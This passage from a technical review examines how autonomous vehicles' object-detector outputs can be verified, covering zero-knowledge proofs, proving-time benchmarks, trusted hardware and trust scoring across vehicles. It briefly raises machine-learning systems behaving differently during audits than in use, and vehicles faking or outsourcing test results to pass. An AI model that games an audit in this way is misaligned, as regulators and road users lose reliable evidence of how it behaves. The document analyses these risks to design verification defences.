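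14.7D ≥ 14.7vt + v².

At 30 metres and 13.41 m/s, the left side is 441 and the right side is 377, so the vehicle is safe. The comparison needs only a few more multiplications and should add little to the proving time.

Even the better circuit accepts whatever speed, position and detection score the vehicle enters. The team concedes that a vehicle can supply favourable values, because nothing proves that the stated model ran on real sensor data. It also leaves attacks on the sensors out of scope. These limits are hard to reconcile with the paper's own list of adversaries, which includes a vehicle that falsely claims to see an obstacle. Such a vehicle only has to enter a high detection score. Its proof will be valid, and under the protocol the receiver then treats the report as "validated truth".

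The signature and the commitment are more useful against such a vehicle than the proof is. They tie the false report to a particular certificate, so investigators can find the vehicle afterwards and compare the values it committed to with the data in its crash recorder. That may deter a fleet operator, but it doesn't help a receiving vehicle that has already braked for an imaginary obstacle.

### Auditing a detector on five pictures

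In the second case study, the authority audits a vehicle by sending it a set of test pictures. The vehicle runs its detector on them and proves that the detector passed, without revealing the boxes it drew.

A detection counts as correct if it has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the true box. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes of 10 × 10 pixels are offset horizontally by 2 pixels, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67. A typical threshold for the overlap is 0.5.

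The team's test used five pictures containing 20 objects, five of which were critical to safety. The detector reported 16 objects and was right about 15, a precision of 94%. It found 15 of the 20, a recall of 75%. But it failed because it found only four of the five critical objects, and the rule requires all of them. With the graphics card, calculating the witness took 33 milliseconds, generating the proof took 54 and verifying it took 20.

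The proof shows that the boxes were scored correctly, but not that a detector produced them, because the circuit never runs the network on the pictures. The correct boxes are also public inputs that the vehicle needs to make the proof. A dishonest vehicle could submit them as its own detections and get a perfect score without running any model.

The authority could prevent copying by withholding the answers until the vehicle has committed to its detections, but the vehicle could still send the pictures to a much better detector in a data centre. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that machine learning systems could behave differently during tests, as software did in the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. A short deadline would make outside help harder, but attesting the running detector would be a stronger remedy.

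Five pictures are also far too few for a real audit. If each picture contains one critical object, a detector that misses one in ten would still find all five 59% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 99% of critical objects, a detector would have to find every one in about 300 pictures, 60 times as many. Proving time grows in proportion to circuit size, so the proof would take about three seconds, which is acceptable for a parked car.

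### Why it is harder to prove the whole network

A circuit that included the detector itself would prove that the boxes came from that detector and those pictures. The difficulty is the amount of arithmetic. A single layer that applies 3 × 3 filters to a 224 × 224 picture, with 64 channels in and 64 out, needs

224² × 9 × 64 × 64 = 1.85 billion multiplications,

and a network has many layers.

Each multiplication also takes more computation inside a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips work with numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use remainders after division by a prime of about 256 bits. On 32-bit hardware, the ordinary method splits one 256-bit multiplication into 64 smaller ones. The prover must also account for every value passed between layers, and these values can take up far more memory than the model. Functions such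 as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, take many additions and multiplications to express, so the prover usually shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of permitted pairs.

Modern systems reduce the work with a method called sumcheck, which suits neural networks because each neuron adds up many products. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the steps. Suppose the prover claims that the function

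h(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3b + 4ab

adds up to 18 over the four cases in which a and b are 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the cases b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the result, 5 + 8a. The verifier checks that a = 0 and a = 1 give 5 and 13, which add up to 18.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say a = 7, for which the prover's formula gives 61.
3. The prover sends h(7, b) = 15 + 31b. The verifier checks that b = 0 and b = 1 give 15 and 46, which add up to 61.
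4. The verifier picks b = 4, for which the formula gives 139, and checks that h(7, 4) is 139 as well.

A prover who claims a total of 19 has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 5 + 9a. This formula matches the true one only at a = 0, and a verifier who picks a from an enormous range of numbers will almost certainly pick another value. The prover must then keep lying and will almost certainly fail the last check.

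With a million terms, the verifier needs only about 20 rounds, but the prover must process all million terms in the first round. This is why checking a proof can take milliseconds when making it takes minutes. To broadcast a proof, the prover replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of its own earlier messages, so the verifier doesn't have to reply.

### Proof times for vision models

Hasan and colleagues decided against proving the whole network because of how long proofs took in earlier systems. They cite 20 to 30 seconds for a proof of VGG-16, an image classifier, with zkCNN (2021), and 52.9 seconds for a proof with ZKML (2024). An older system, vCNN, took up to eight hours. The zkCNN figure may be too low. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* that their system proves VGG-16 in 12.6 seconds and is 6.7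 times faster than zkCNN, which implies that zkCNN took about 84 seconds in their comparison.

Newer systems have reduced proving times. Qu and colleagues designed a protocol specifically for convolutions, the filtering steps that dominate most vision networks. Sanjaya and colleagues split the network into groups of layers and prove them in parallel, which cut the time for AlexNet, an older classifier, from 24.63 to 9.84 seconds. Neighbouring groups share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so the prover can't use different values in the two proofs.

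Scaramuzza and colleagues ran general-purpose proof software on an Apple M4 Pro computer. They tested five versions of MobileNet-v2, a compact classifier, with 0.4 to 3.5 million weights. All five took about 7.8 seconds because the software padded each circuit to the same size. Polyhedra, a proof-software company, reports the shortest time, about 2.2 seconds for VGG-16 on one processor core, but its test used CIFAR-10 pictures, which measure only 32 × 32 pixels.

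Proving times vary widely in two other results. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports about 15 seconds per frame on a computing cluster for a small network that detects faked video. *ZKTorch* (2025), a compiler that handles many types of model, took more than an hour and a half for ResNet-50.

| Source | Network | Time for one proof | Camera frames in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedra | VGG-16, 32 × 32 pictures | 2.2 s | 66 |
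| Scaramuzza and colleagues | MobileNet-v2 | 7.8 s | 234 |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | AlexNet | 9.84 s | 295 |
| Qu and colleagues | VGG-16 | 12.6 s | 378 |
| *Towards Trustworthy AI* | Small video classifier | 15 s | 450 |
| *ZKTorch* | ResNet-50 | 6,270.5 s | 188,115 |

The last column assumes 30 frames a second. The machines, picture sizes and levels of security differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. But even if a proof takes 2.2 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 61 metres before the proof is ready, which is too late for a braking decision.

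More computers would produce more proofs per second but would not necessarily finish each proof sooner. Xia and colleagues list a system, BatchZK, that produces 9.52 proofs a second for a convolutional network on a graphics card. It works on many proofs at once, so each one can take much longer than a tenth of a second.

These networks only put one label on a picture, so they are also simpler than a car's detector, which finds many objects and may combine several cameras with LiDAR. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that fast methods for one family of networks don't automatically work for the many kinds of layer in modern vision systems. *Beyond Training* estimates that zero-knowledge proofs of inference are roughly five to ten years from being ready for large commercial AI services, and finds that none of four major providers offers them.

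### Proving only the disputed frames

A car doesn't have to prove every frame while it is driving. Xia and colleagues describe an approach in which the prover commits to its data immediately and makes a proof only on request. A car could store a signed commitment to each frame and its output, and an investigator could ask for proofs after a crash. At 12.6 seconds per frame, proving ten seconds of video (300 frames) would take 63 minutes on one machine, which is acceptable in an investigation. Proofs for a real detector would take longer, but even a week might be tolerable.

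The proof would have to identify the validated weights as well as the network's structure. Xia and colleagues point out that someone can choose a large network's weights so that it does no more than a much smaller one, and a proof that the large network ran correctly would still be valid. The regulator could keep a commitment to the approved weights in the register that Regulation 156 already requires.

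The arithmetic in the proof must also match the arithmetic in the car. A proof covers a version of the network that uses whole numbers, and Scaramuzza and colleagues report a relative error of up to 0.001 compared with the original. An error of this size can remove a detection whose score is close to the threshold, as can differences between two builds of a compiled engine. A detector that already runs in whole numbers in the car would avoid this error if the proof reproduces its rounding exactly.

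The approved model may also differ from the one that controls the car, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. A manufacturer could run one detector for braking and use the approved one only to make proofs. The proofs would be valid, but they would describe outputs that never reached the brakes. To close the gap, the car needs attestation of the running software or a tamper-resistant record of the messages the brakes received.

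### A signed result from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can supply evidence for every frame with much less overhead. It runs the network and signs the input's hash, the model's hash, the output and a nonce as one message. If it signed them separately, a car could falsely pair a genuine frame with the output from a different one.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite two older systems that ran image classifiers with Intel's SGX, a TEE for ordinary processors. These systems took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as unprotected inference. With the same slowdown, the Aachen team's detector would take 26 to 52 milliseconds per frame instead of 24.4. Only the lower end of that range fits between two camera frames. SGX's small protected memory caused part of the slowdown, so a chip designed for the purpose could do better, but it would have to protect the AI accelerator as well as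 the main processor.

Hashing adds some time too. The model's hash can stay in protected memory after start-up, but each new frame has to be hashed. A raw frame of 12.4 MB takes about 6 milliseconds to hash at 2 GB a second. The car could reduce this time by hashing the smaller image that goes into the network, as long as the TEE also did the cropping and scaling.

A TEE's evidence is only as trustworthy as its hardware. Somebody who extracts the signing key, as the Berlin team did with the identity key of Tesla's computer, can sign any output for any input. With a zero-knowledge proof, even an attacker with complete control of the car can't prove that the approved network gave an answer it didn't give. But the attacker can still feed the network a false picture, so both methods need frames signed by the camera or by trusted software close to it.

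Hasan and colleagues name TEEs as the natural next step for their framework, which seems right. A TEE is the practical choice while the car is moving, and a proof of the whole network is worth computing when a court or regulator has reason to distrust both the carmaker and the chip maker. The small proofs in their case studies could still be useful on top of a TEE if the TEE signed the private values used in them. A receiver could then learn that a vehicle was keeping a safe distance without learning its speed.

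### Comparing reports from several vehicles

Receivers can also judge a report by comparing it with what others see. *CONClave* (Andert, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024), a system built at Arizona State University, does this for cars and roadside cameras at a junction.

First, each participant must show that both its manufacturer and a government body have approved it. Short-lived tokens from roadside units let cars check each other without contacting a central server. This prevents one attacker from posing as many cars. The participants then exchange their sensor reports, along with copies of the reports they received from others, and vote on which messages were sent. At this stage they agree only on who sent what, so that they all work from the same data.

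The software then combines the reports into an estimate of where each object is and scores every participant against it. In simplified form, the score is

distance from the combined estimate / expected error.

If a camera normally has an error of half a metre and places a car 1.5 metres from the combined estimate, it scores 3. A high score means the participant is less accurate than it should be. The system scores a participant on an object only if at least three sensors have detected it and the combined position is three times as accurate as the participant's own. Participants also lose trust if they fail to report an object they should have been able to see. A participant can't avoid losing trust by declaring its sensors to be very poor, because the system sets a minimum standard for accuracy.

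Andert and colleagues tested this with four one-tenth-scale cars and two fixed cameras. They added 1,100 faults and attacks to the recorded data and counted each as detected if the participant's score rose to 1.2 times its normal level within 60 seconds.

| Fault or attack | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or LiDAR knocked out of position | 300 | 96.7% |
| Software errors in positions or weighting | 300 | 83.5% |
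| Objects removed or inserted | 300 | 67.3% |
| Communication faults and attacks | 200 | 100% |

TruPercept, an earlier trust-scoring method, detected about 30% of the shifted sensors, about a third of the faults in each of the next two rows, and 20% of the communication problems. The new system detected a camera that had turned by just two degrees. Neither a zero-knowledge proof nor a TEE would reveal this error, because the car's software would be running correctly on genuine images.

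The result for removed and inserted objects is less reassuring, since those attacks matter most for braking. One in three went undetected, and a car that reports a nonexistent pedestrian at a junction could cause a crash in much less than a minute, well before its score changes. Andert and colleagues also report no false alarm rate, and they tested objects removed or inserted by only a single car. Several hacked cars with valid credentials could outvote the honest ones by sending the same false data.

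The method is also weakest where sharing is most valuable, because if only one car can see the cyclist behind the building, no other sensors can confirm its report. The receiver has to judge the report by the sender's earlier record and whatever evidence comes with the message. A signed result from a TEE or a good trust score from previous junctions would help. Without either, the car should treat the report as a warning and slow down enough to stop if the cyclist appears. If the report is false, the car loses a few seconds. Emergency braking should need stronger evidence, because a false report could then cause a rear-end collision.
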